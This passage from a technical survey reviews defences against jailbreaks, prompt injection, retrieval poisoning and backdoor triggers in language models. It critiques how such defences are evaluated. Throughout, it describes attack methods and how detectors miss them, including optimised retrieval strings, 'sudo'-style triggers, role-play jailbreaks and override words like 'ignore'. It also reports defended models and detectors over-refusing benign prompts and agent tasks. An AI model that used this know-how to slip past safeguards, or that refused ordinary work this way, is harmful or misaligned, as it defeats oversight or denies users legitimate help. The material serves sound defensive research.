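Unlike the guarantees for erase-and-check and SmoothLLM, MELON's mathematical analysis includes a limit on false positives. It applies to an extended version that runs the agent with $n$ different neutral prompts and flags the action if the average similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If $\mu_B$ is the expected similarity for a benign action and $\mu_B<\theta$, then

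$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}]\le e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}.$$

With $\mu_B=0.3$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 masked runs, the limit is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. Zhu and colleagues print a value about half as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error. The formula assumes the runs are independent. It doesn't help with the to-do list, where nearly every masked run that follows instructions will make the same calls as the original. The expected similarity is therefore above the threshold, and extra runs make the false alarm more certain.

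MELON also misses attacks that don't need a tool. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 missed attacks and found that 48 worked through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. In ten others, the agent already had some of the information the attack needed during the original run, so it skipped a tool call that it made in the masked run. In the rest, the agent invented information or tools. The ordinary version of MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls.

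### Random masks and exact masks in retrieval

A planted document can't influence an agent that never retrieves it. Many systems find documents by converting the user's question and every stored text into vectors and returning the closest few. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary injected text was never retrieved for natural questions, so its attack combines a short string that gets the document retrieved with the malicious instruction itself.

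To find the string, the attacker samples many random strings, attaches each to the instruction, and measures how close the result is to the target question. They keep the best strings, sample new ones that favour the same tokens in the same positions, and repeat. Strings as short as ten tokens achieved nearly 100% retrieval across 11 document collections and eight embedding models, which produce the vectors.

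Masking could in principle undo this by moving the document's vector away from the question's. With up to ten random tokens hidden, the planted document was reportedly still retrieved 100% of the time, while hiding exactly the attack's tokens lowered that rate. This difference is plausible because a few random masks usually leave most of the retrieval string visible.

This experiment measures retrieval, not classification. A document that still ranks among the top five after masking might or might not raise a detector's score, and its rank can't be used to estimate how often a detector would flag benign documents. The result fits the earlier calculation that light random masks often miss an attack. Chang and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested don't prevent malicious text from being retrieved.

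### Hiding every token in turn

A defender who doesn't know where a trigger is can make one copy of the prompt per token and mask a different token in each, so one copy is certain to hide a single-token trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a detector called UNMASK. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all mask tokens and fills in several positions at a time. Like BERT, it was trained to restore masked tokens, so prompts with masked tokens should resemble its training data.

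For each token, UNMASK first measures influence, which is how much the model's initial predictions for the answer change when that token is hidden. It averages the change over the five most affected positions. It then measures how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the token. If $c$ is the probability the model gives the hidden token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and $m$ is the probability when the whole prompt is masked, the independence score is

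$$\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

Suppose the hidden word is "French" in a translation request, and seeing the context raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.1. Its independence is then about 0.01. A trigger such as "sudo" at the start of the same request might have a probability of 0.0001 with or without the context, which gives an independence of 0.5. UNMASK multiplies each word's influence by its independence and uses the highest product in the prompt as the suspicion score, so a word that fits its context gets a low product even if its influence is high.

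Wang and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, using clean prompts that were identical to the attacked ones except that they lacked the trigger. UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts on average at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best adapted baseline caught 54.8%. Another baseline hid a random 30% of the tokens in each of 50 copies of the prompt and averaged the change. For the eight models with one of the two attacks, it caught 2% to 13% of triggered prompts in seven and 49% in the eighth, compared with the 5% that random guessing would catch.

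Influence alone was unreliable too. For four backdoors in the LLaDA model, it caught 96%, 67%, 5% and 2% of triggered prompts, while combining it with independence caught at least 99% at the same false-positive rate. For the two backdoors that influence mostly missed, hiding an ordinary word must often have changed the predicted answer at least as much as hiding the trigger. Even in a model trained on masked text, this contradicts the assumption that masking affects clean text less than attacked text.

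Setting UNMASK's threshold requires no examples of attacks. Wang and colleagues scored 50 clean prompts and, for a target false-positive rate of 5%, set the threshold at the third-highest score. They then counted false positives on 50 other clean prompts. On models without backdoors, the false-positive rate ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings.

With only 50 prompts for each step, both the threshold and the measured rate are uncertain. If the new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, the expected false-positive rate is 3/51, or 5.9%, slightly above the target. For one set of 50 calibration prompts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Testing on another 50 narrows this range only a little, since three false alarms in 50 have a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. Each false alarm among 50 prompts adds two percentage points, so a figure such as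 5.2% must be an average over several tests. If those tests reuse the same prompts, as in the main experiments, averaging evens out the effect of how the prompts were divided but adds no new prompts.

A larger check on coding prompts, with 250 for calibration and 250 for testing, gave a false-positive rate of 4.6%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 8%. A tester would need about 1,800 clean prompts to measure a rate near 5% to within one percentage point. Fifty calibration prompts are too few for a 1% false-positive target, because even a threshold set at the highest of the 50 scores would have an expected false-positive rate of about 2%.

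When Wang and colleagues used common words as triggers, UNMASK caught every prompt with the trigger "please", "given" or "function" at a 5% false-positive rate. Longer triggers were sometimes harder to detect, because the other trigger words stay visible when UNMASK hides one. With the trigger "beautiful butterfly gone", recall fell to 61% for one of the four backdoors.

The clean prompts are ordinary requests, and none includes a harmless word inserted where it doesn't belong. Several of the triggers were rare words such as "kerfuffle" and "widdershins". Inserting the same words into prompts for a model without a backdoor would show whether UNMASK responds only to the backdoor or partly to the odd word.

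## Independent re-tests on jailbreaks written in ordinary language

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own defence, sometimes comparing it with rival defences. In an August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues tested six defences designed by others on 100 jailbreak prompts. They took the prompts from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own. The prompts rely on role-play, assumed personas, hypothetical scenarios and rewording, and contain no optimised suffix. They average about 400 tokens, compared with 16 for the bare harmful requests in Kumar and colleagues' data.

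Pratap and colleagues identified the assumption each defence depends on and, before inspecting the data, wrote down what should happen if ordinary-language attacks violated it. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that damaging a few characters would leave the attack intact, so attack success would stay at or above the undefended rate. For erase-and-check, they predicted that the success rate would not change with the amount of text erased.

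The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In Semantic Smoothing, a language model paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites the prompt several times, and the defence then takes a vote over the responses. The table omits the sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations and was tested against different attacks.

| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Other four models | Mean of all six |
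|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 0 | 13.33 |
| SmoothLLM | 38 | 49 | 0 to 4 | 15.17 |
| Erase-and-check | 20 | 43 | 0 to 11 | 13.16 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36 | 28 | 0 | 10.66 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32 | 62.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 16.00 |
| Perplexity filter | 11 | 52 | 0 to 5 | 11.53 |

No defence changed the mean by more than 2.7 points, and if the runs are independent, chance could explain each of these differences. But the means don't show the large changes on Phi-4 and Granite, the only models that failed to refuse some prompts when run without a defence.

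### The rise on Phi-4 and the fall on Granite

SmoothLLM raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that altering characters leaves the request understandable but makes it look less like the text Phi-4 was trained to refuse. If so, altering more characters should raise attack success further, but they didn't test this.

Voting could explain part of the rise even if the damage had no effect. A prompt that jailbreaks the model in 75% of single attempts succeeds on a majority of ten copies 92% of the time. If all the successful prompts were like this, voting would raise the success rate from 24% to about 30%. Chance may account for some of the rest. The audit reports a p-value of about 0.03, but it includes ten such comparisons on Phi-4 and Granite. If those were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

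Self-Denoised Smoothing cut attack success on Granite from 56% to 28%, a fall too large to be due to chance. In this test, the defence hid 30% of the tokens, had the model refill them, and voted over seven copies. Pratap and colleagues think the masks sometimes removed enough of the role-play for Granite to refuse. The same defence raised attack success on Phi-4 from 24% to 36%, though that change could be due to chance. The results are also uncertain because 43 of the 600 runs with this defence ended in errors, and the audit doesn't say which models they involved.

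### When the harm is the meaning

Pratap and colleagues argue that these defences look for an attack in the wrong place. A fluent jailbreak may spread its request across a character's background, a plot and instructions about the form of the answer, so erasing part of the prompt may not leave a plainly worded request behind.

Refilling masked words can restore the jailbreak, because the model is supposed to produce a coherent text and the most coherent text is often the original prompt. For example, if a story describes a character who answers every MASK, "question" is an obvious guess, and filling it in recovers the sentence. Paraphrasing has the same weakness, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful request.

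Masking more of the prompt would eventually destroy the story, but it would also destroy the meaning of many benign prompts. This limits how much altered copies can help against fluent jailbreaks. An optimised suffix breaks under changes that leave ordinary text readable. Because a fluent jailbreak is written like ordinary text, it withstands about as much alteration.

The diagnosis fits most of the results but explains Granite's less well. If refilling always rebuilt the attack, attack success should not have halved on Granite, the most vulnerable model. The audit had predicted that outcomes would depend on the model and that voting would amplify noise. That prediction is loose enough to fit both the fall in attack success on Granite and the rise on Phi-4.

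### How far the audit can be trusted

Even without a defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so no defence could improve their results. They may have refused partly because the prompts were old. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested three well-known persona prompts, allowing up to five attempts per request. On Vicuna, an older model, the prompts succeeded for at least 95% of harmful requests. On GPT-4o they never succeeded, although the same requests in plain words succeeded 7% of the time. Luo and Han think that newer models have been trained to resist these personas. But an attack in which a language model rewrites each request still succeeded for 87% of requests on GPT-4o, with up to 80 attempts. Low success with prompts that have circulated for years is therefore weak evidence of how well newly written ones would work.

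Some of the audit's results must also have a cause other than the defence. Erase-and-check either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Yet under erase-and-check, attack success rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 4% on Gemma 4. The models' answers must have varied between runs, or the set-up must have differed in some other way. If such differences can add 11 points with a filter in place, they could also account for much of the 14-point rise on Phi-4.

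The results for different erasure depths raise a similar problem. Attack success was 13.16% whether the defender erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues take this as confirmation that no removable section contains the attack. But separate runs would normally differ by a few successful jailbreaks even if erasing had no effect, so the identical figures may mean that all three conditions used the same model answers.

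The counts for individual prompts are also hard to reconcile with the published method. In 283 of the 1,800 erase-and-check records, every shortened version counted as unsafe, so under the flag-if-any rule the defence should have blocked all 283. Yet the audit counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Perhaps "unsafe" describes the main model's answers rather than the filter's verdicts.

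All the success rates depend on Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that judged whether each answer was harmful. Three people checked some of its labels, but the audit doesn't report how often they agreed with it. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), show how much a judge's labels can depend on the prompt it is given with each answer. They tested another classifier twice on the same saved answers. It labelled 3% to 18% of them harmful when given the original harmful request, and 83% to 94% when given the jailbreak prompt built from that request.

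The audit contains no benign prompts, so it does not measure how often a filter would block harmless requests. It reports that 93.84% of erase-and-check conversations had no false positives, but every conversation began with an attack. A "false positive" here is presumably an attack that the filter flagged although the model would have refused it anyway. The audit also did not adapt its prompts to the defences, and attackers who know the defence generally succeed more often than such tests suggest.

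### Recall and false positives together

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested guardrails on nine kinds of attack and two sets of benign prompts in *SoK*, which is separate from the other paper with "SoK" in its title. They had previously designed one of the guardrails, SelfDefend, but none of the four compared here. Gradient Cuff computes a kind of instability score by measuring how sharply the main model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. WildGuard, like GuardReasoner, is a safety model that reads the unaltered prompt.

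The table gives recall in per cent. "Public jailbreaks" are 1,000 human-written prompts collected online, the attack most similar to the audit's. The false-positive rates are for OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that seem toxic. Wang and colleagues plot these rates but don't print most of the numbers. They report the highest rate as 22.1% and place every guardrail on a scale between the lowest and the highest. The estimates below assume the lowest rate is close to zero.

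| Guardrail | All attacks, Llama 3 | All attacks, Vicuna | Public jailbreaks, Llama 3 | Public jailbreaks, Vicuna | False positives, OR-Bench (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 51 | 15 | 74 | 21 | 11 |
| Gradient Cuff | 73 | 43 | 94 | 65 | 10 |
| WildGuard | 65 | 65 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| GuardReasoner | 72 | 73 | 99 | 99 | 10 |

The false-positive rates are similar enough that the recall figures for Llama 3 can be compared almost directly. SmoothLLM caught fewer attacks than WildGuard or GuardReasoner, which both read the unaltered prompt. Gradient Cuff did as well as GuardReasoner on Llama 3 but much worse on Vicuna. SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff both rely on the main model's refusals, and Vicuna refuses less reliably. WildGuard and GuardReasoner may have an advantage on public jailbreaks, since their training data could include similar prompts.

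SmoothLLM's recall on Llama 3 also includes many attacks that the model would have refused without the defense. SmoothLLM either reduced attack success slightly or increased it. With public jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 47.4% to 40.2% on Vicuna but rose from 7.8% to 11.5% on Llama 3. With 1,000 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain that rise. The audit also found a rise on Phi-4, but the Llama 3 result comes from a larger sample and a different judge, GPT-4o.

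Across all nine attacks, average success on Llama 3 rose from 23.7% to 30.3% under SmoothLLM because the success rate of one multi-turn attack rose from 22.7% to 89.3%. Without that attack, the average is 23.8% undefended and 23.0% with SmoothLLM. On both models, the attack's success rate under SmoothLLM equals the share of its prompts that SmoothLLM let through, which suggests that the scoring may have differed.

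Hong and colleagues compared SmoothLLM and JailGuard on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their 20 attacks include ordinary language, encoded requests and optimised text, so the results aren't specific to fluent jailbreaks. On benign tasks, they measured added refusals and lost accuracy on IFEval's instructions. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Defence and models | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Safe answers turned harmful | Added refusals, benign tasks | Change on IFEval |
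|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, six hosted models | 26.5 | 22.8 | 6.7 | 0.4 | −9.7 |
| SmoothLLM, five open models | 37.9 | 30.5 | 9.1 | 3.1 | −13.9 |
| JailGuard, six hosted models | 26.6 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 26.4 | −12.4 |
| JailGuard, five open models | 37.9 | 17.5 | 3.4 | 34.4 | −19.2 |

JailGuard blocked more attacks than SmoothLLM but also refused many harmless tasks. A filter that refused 26.4% of all prompts at random would lower attack success on the hosted models from 26.6% to 19.6%. JailGuard lowered it to 16.5%, so much of its apparent protection could come from refusing more prompts of every kind. SmoothLLM added few refusals, but its answers followed instructions less well.

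The share of safe answers that turned harmful offers some support for Pratap and colleagues' explanation of the rise on Phi-4. On the open models, SmoothLLM turned safe answers harmful for 11.3% of harmful requests, even when they contained no jailbreak. But the rate on such requests was 6.6% for GradSafe, a detector that presumably passes accepted prompts on unchanged, so differences between runs may explain part of SmoothLLM's figure.

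Erase-and-check did better against fluent attacks in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a rival defence. Of the defences compared, it gave the strongest protection against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, although its guarantee doesn't cover the readable prompts that PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo produce. Its filter probably detected the harm in the whole prompt or in one of the many fragments it checked. But the main model's helpfulness declined significantly, as it did when Lin and colleagues re-ran erase-and-check on IFEval.

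## Controlled tests of trigger words and other surface cues

The re-tests measured how often defences block harmless prompts, but not which feature of a prompt causes the block. To look for the cause, an experimenter can change one feature of a harmless prompt, such as a word or its position, and score both versions. Masking also changes a prompt without changing its intent, so these experiments come close to measuring what masking does to harmless text.

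### Shortcut learning

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training data. If a surface feature separates them well and is easier to detect than intent, the classifier can minimise its loss by relying on that feature, a behaviour researchers call shortcut learning.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, and the word "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks and six of the benign prompts. A training prompt with "ignore" is then an attack 99% of the time. In the first worked example, only 1,000 of the service's 1,000,000 prompts are attacks. If the word appears in attacks and benign prompts at the same rates as in training, 600 attacks and 5,994 benign prompts contain it, so only 9% of the prompts with "ignore" are attacks. Training does little to teach the classifier the exceptions, because six mistakes barely affect its loss.

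Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, state the condition formally. For a prompt $x$ with label $z$ and surface feature $\phi(x)$, they expect a shortcut when

$$I(\phi(x);z)\gg I(\text{intent}(x);z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Taken literally, this can't happen in correctly labelled data, because intent then determines the label and no feature can reveal more. The argument does work if "intent" means the model's own imperfect reading of it. A small classifier can spot the word "ignore" far more reliably than it can tell a question about typos from an attempt to override instructions.

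Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, describe three surface cues in the data that developers use to train defences. Attacks often contain words like "ignore" and "override", which few benign examples do. Planted instructions tend to come late in a prompt, after the user's task. Security topics are also more common in attacks. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, add that when a model only has to predict a label, its training loss doesn't require it to account for the rest of the text.

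### Harmless sentences with trigger words

*InjecGuard* tests for over-defence with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words. Its developers found candidate words by comparing frequency rankings in attack data and benign data. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise then discarded irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining words to write 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the developers reviewed them by hand.

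The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that each detector flagged. Fmops and Deepset are small open classifiers, Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and Prompt Guard is the first version of Meta's detector.

| Detector | NotInject (harmless) | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 | 91.5 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 | 93.5 |
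| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4 | 13.8 | 48.6 |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4 | 9.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 28.3 |

The first three detectors flagged harmless sentences with trigger words slightly more often than they flagged attacks. ProtectAI v2 did only a little better, flagging 43% of the harmless sentences and 49% of the attacks. Every sentence in NotInject is benign, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. The comparison in *InjecGuard* of accuracy below 60% to near-random guessing therefore means little. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 harmless sentences, but it also missed most attacks.

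These figures aren't enough to establish that the trigger words cause the false positives, because NotInject has no matching sentences without the words, and the sentences GPT-4o-mini generated may differ from ordinary prompts in other ways.

### Removing the trigger words

Li and colleagues planned a better test that would compare each benign prompt with two altered versions, one with an added trigger word such as "sudo" or "override" and one with an added technical term of similar length. If only the trigger word raised the refusal rate, the word itself would be the cause.

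The rates they report come from a different comparison, between roughly 4,000 ordinary benign prompts and the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words each. They write that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points while the matched control words don't, but they give no figures for the controls. The reported rates show a rise that large for only two of the five detectors, and with three trigger words per prompt rather than one.

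They also deleted the trigger words from the same 113 sentences and ran the detectors again. This is the closest their study comes to masking benign text. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts | Sentences with three trigger words | Same sentences, trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
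| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Fmops | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The first two columns use different prompts, so trigger words alone don't explain the gap between them. For Lakera Guard, the columns may also describe different versions of the product. *InjecGuard* reported that it flagged 42 of all 339 NotInject sentences, but here it flagged about 66 (58.5%) of just 113, so something in the product or its settings must have changed. Yet its rate on ordinary prompts is 9.1% in both studies, and the rates for ProtectAI v2, Fmops and Deepset agree to within a tenth of a point. Li and colleagues may have reused the earlier figures for ordinary prompts. If so, part of Lakera Guard's rise from 9.1% to 58.5% could come from that change.

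The last two columns are easier to interpret because they cover the same sentences. Deleting the trigger words cut ProtectAI v2's false positives from 61 sentences to 27, and Prompt Guard 2's from 13 to 2. Hiding words can therefore lower the false-positive rate if the detector was wrongly flagging sentences because of those words.

A defender who hides words at random would seldom get this benefit. In a 20-word prompt with three trigger words, masking six words at random hides all three in only 1.8% of copies. Even a single trigger word stays visible in 70% of copies, so a majority vote would usually still reflect it. A rule that flags a prompt if any version of it is flagged never clears a prompt that the detector flags unmasked.

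Deliberately hiding known trigger words would work better on benign text, but "ignore" and "override" are also evidence of real injections. Li and colleagues deleted words only from benign prompts, so their test doesn't measure how much recall a defender would lose. Raising the threshold might reduce false positives at least as much.

### What the remaining false positives imply

After the deletion, ProtectAI v2 still flagged 23.8% of the sentences, ten percentage points more than its rate on ordinary prompts, and Lakera Guard flagged almost half. These detectors may be reacting to other words, to technical topics or to the style of the sentences.

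The detectors may also be reacting to the deletion. Li and colleagues write that the semantic content stays the same. That is true of the intent, but deleting "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning?" leaves the ungrammatical "Can I this warning?" If a detector tends to flag broken sentences, the gaps cause some of the remaining false positives, and the trigger words caused more of the original false positives than the table suggests. Deleting three ordinary words from each sentence instead would measure the effect of the gaps, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

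Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two of the 113 sentences after up to three words were deleted from each, so gaps of this size can have caused very few false alarms. It flagged a smaller share of these sentences than of ordinary prompts, which confirms that the two sets differ in more than their trigger words. Deepset's classifier, by contrast, flags two-thirds of ordinary prompts. Deleting the trigger words reduced the number of sentences it flagged by only one, so its false positives must have a broader cause.

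### Training against the shortcut

*InjecGuard* also proposes a way to train a detector that relies less on trigger words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *PIGuard*, which is now the detector's name too. They first train a small encoder on about 77,000 examples, then run it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so the encoder must have learned a false association for any token it flags. They have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 benign texts that each use one to three of these tokens, then add the texts to the training data and retrain from scratch.

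The table gives the percentage of texts that the detector flagged at each stage.

| Training data | NotInject | Ordinary benign prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected examples | 24.8 | 21.5 | 70.2 |
| Plus 435 attacks in formats such as email and CSV | 35.7 | 18.6 | 76.0 |
| Plus benign texts with the flagged tokens | 12.7 | 14.3 | 77.4 |

The 435 extra attacks made up only 0.6% of the training data but raised false positives on NotInject by 11 points. They improved the detector on both other measures, so a developer who didn't test harmless sentences with trigger words would have missed the problem. Adding the benign texts then lowered false positives on both benign sets without lowering recall, which raising the threshold alone could not do. An older method of suppressing shortcuts reduced false positives on NotInject to 13.3%, but recall fell to 65.5%.

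*InjecGuard* reports a 30.8% gain over ProtectAI v2 (30.4% in the published version). This is a relative gain in the average of the three accuracies, which rose about 20 points, from 63.8% to 83.5%.

NotInject is a favourable test for this method because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the test sentences and the extra training texts, using one to three trigger words in each. *InjecGuard* acknowledges that NotInject may underestimate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare, and *PIDS-Bench* points out the same limitation. The smaller improvement on ordinary prompts, from 18.6% to 14.3%, is better evidence that the method helps with other kinds of text.

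Checking a single token is an extreme form of masking because it hides the rest of the prompt. A detector that flags isolated tokens could also raise false alarms under erase-and-check, whose shortest fragments contain only a few tokens. The extra training texts are complete sentences, so *InjecGuard*'s tests don't show whether retraining also corrects how the detector classifies such fragments.

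Lek and colleagues change what the detector has to predict, and they use masking to do it. Their detector, LLaDA-Guard, hides random parts of a prompt and estimates how probable the hidden words are, once on the assumption that the prompt is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. Its score for a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x)=\log p(x\mid\text{unsafe})-\log p(x\mid\text{safe}),$$

and it flags the prompt if the score is positive. Every word contributes to the total. Suppose "override" adds 3 to the score of a harmless 20-word request and each of the other 19 words subtracts 0.2. The total is −0.8, so the request passes, although a trigger word that added 5 would still get it flagged. Masking doesn't discard evidence here, because the detector compares its predictions with the real words. Lek and colleagues report less over-defence on benign prompts with unsafe-looking cues than existing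 detectors show, but they trained theirs to recognise unsafe content in general rather than prompt injection.

### Position in the prompt

Li and colleagues also tested whether defences react to where a text appears. They put two unrelated benign questions in one prompt and recorded how often each went unanswered. They tested StruQ and SecAlign, which retrain the main model to resist planted instructions and aren't detectors. The table gives the percentage of unanswered questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

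| Main model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

In the Llama 3 tests, Li and colleagues put the second question in a field for untrusted data. StruQ and SecAlign train the model not to follow instructions in that field, so the results partly reflect the defences working as intended. The Mistral results are stronger evidence of a position effect because both questions were in the same instruction. However, "unanswered" covers any response without a recognisable answer, so the Mistral count includes responses that simply stop after the first question.

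When each prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often, while the undefended model kept answering. Li and colleagues also claim that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but they compare accuracy before and after defence training without varying the topic, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of topic.

Lek and colleagues tested whether the position of words affects detectors by revealing a prompt one token at a time and recording the score. In a harmless request about a fictional person's credit card, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the scores of ordinary safety models, and moving it could reverse the verdict. This example uses three versions of one prompt, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

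Erase-and-check erases a prompt from the end, which produces the same fragments as revealing it from the left. It is therefore prone to false alarms when the words that make a request harmless come last. In "What are the credit card details of Donald Duck?", for example, the name that makes the request a joke is erased first.

### Trigger words in technical writing

*The Autonomy Tax* tests StruQ and SecAlign on 61 benign technical texts that contain trigger words. Some cover general topics, such as how to "override timeout settings", and others cover security, such as how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". The table shows how many texts each defended model refused.

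| Defended model | General texts (30) | Security texts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 21 | 22 |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 1 | 14 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 2 | 20 |

StruQ's refusals hardly depended on the topic, whereas SecAlign rarely refused unless a trigger word appeared in a text about security. If SecAlign's refusals depend on this combination, hiding either the trigger word or the security terms might prevent them, but Li and Zhao didn't test this.

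The overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Li and Zhao chose texts that undefended models completed and defended models refused. This selection guaranteed the undefended models' rate of zero. It may also have affected the contrast between topics, for example if most of the general texts were included because StruQ refused them. Li and Zhao report a false refusal rate of 0.2% for Meta's own version of SecAlign, compared with 0.6% for the undefended model. These figures probably come from a separate test with 500 benign prompts, since one refusal among the 61 texts would give a rate of 1.6%. They suggest that defence training doesn't always cause many false refusals.

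Li and Zhao then ran the defended models as agents on the 97 AgentDojo tasks. With SecAlign, the agent refused to take the first step in 47% of tasks on Llama 3 and 46% on Mistral, before reading any outside content. The software then prompts the agent to retry, and Li and Zhao argue that the retries fail in the same way. This fits SecAlign on Mistral, which ran out of steps in 99% of tasks, compared with 49.5% without a defence. It doesn't fit StruQ on Llama 3, which failed the first step in 77% of tasks but ran out of steps in only 20%, so most of the early failures were temporary.

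These studies are not independent replications. Both Li and Zhao took part in the trigger-removal study, and so did two of PIGuard's developers.

### False positives on Wikipedia text

More training can create a new false-positive problem even while overall results improve. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) retrained Prompt Guard 2 on about 32,000 documents from eight sources, including emails, web pages, chat datasets and Wikipedia. Half of the documents had a malicious instruction in the middle. Some of these instructions called for immediate action, while others told the model to wait for a later cue.

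The table shows the detector's results over three epochs, or full passes through the training data. F1 covers all sources, and the other columns show the percentage of Wikipedia texts the detector flagged.

| Stage | Clean Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text with immediate instruction | Wikipedia text with delayed instruction | F1, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0 | not given | not given | 0.240 |
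| Epoch 1 | 0 | 24.5 | 32.8 | 0.934 |
| Epoch 2 | 31.1 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 0.938 |
| Epoch 3 | 47.2 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 0.941 |

Between the first and third epochs, recall on Wikipedia text rose by about 49 points on average, and the false-positive rate rose by 47. The detector flagged many more Wikipedia texts but hardly improved at telling which contained an attack. On every other source, the false-positive rate stayed at or below 3%. A developer who picked the epoch with the best F1 would choose the third, when the detector flags nearly half of clean Wikipedia text.

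Szczepaniak and colleagues call this a shortcut, but it isn't clear how it would help the detector. The clean and attacked documents came from the same sources, so coming from Wikipedia shouldn't predict the label. One possible cause is that the detector read only the first 256 tokens of each document. In a long article, the planted instruction would come after that point, and the detector would be trained on clean-looking text labeled "attack".

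Another result counts against that explanation. Szczepaniak and colleagues also retrained PIShield, a linear classifier that uses the internal state of an unmodified language model. With the same 256-token limit, PIShield caught every attack in Wikipedia text and flagged only 0.3% of the clean text. Unless they prepared PIShield's input differently, the evidence of an attack must usually have fallen within that limit. PIGuard, which they retrained in the same way as Prompt Guard 2, flagged 39.2% of the clean text.

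Before retraining, PIShield had the opposite weakness. It flagged none of the clean Wikipedia texts but 97.6% of the clean texts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions for chatbots. It seems to have detected instructions without distinguishing harmless ones from planted ones.

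## Why masked, encoded or rare text looks suspicious

Trigger words explain only some false positives. A detector may also give a high score to text that is just unusual, such as a sentence with gaps, an encoded string or a misspelt word. Some detectors do this by design, because their developers treat improbable text as a sign of attack. Others learn from labelled examples, and their high scores for text with gaps are a side effect of training.

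### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags prompts that are too improbable under a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the usual definition for a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose a defender replaces one token of such a prompt with a placeholder that has a probability of one in a million. In a ten-token prompt, perplexity rises to about 135, even if the other tokens stay as predictable as before. In a 100-token prompt, it rises only to about 55.

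A harmless typo can raise perplexity more than a change in meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that under GPT-2, an early language model, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045.

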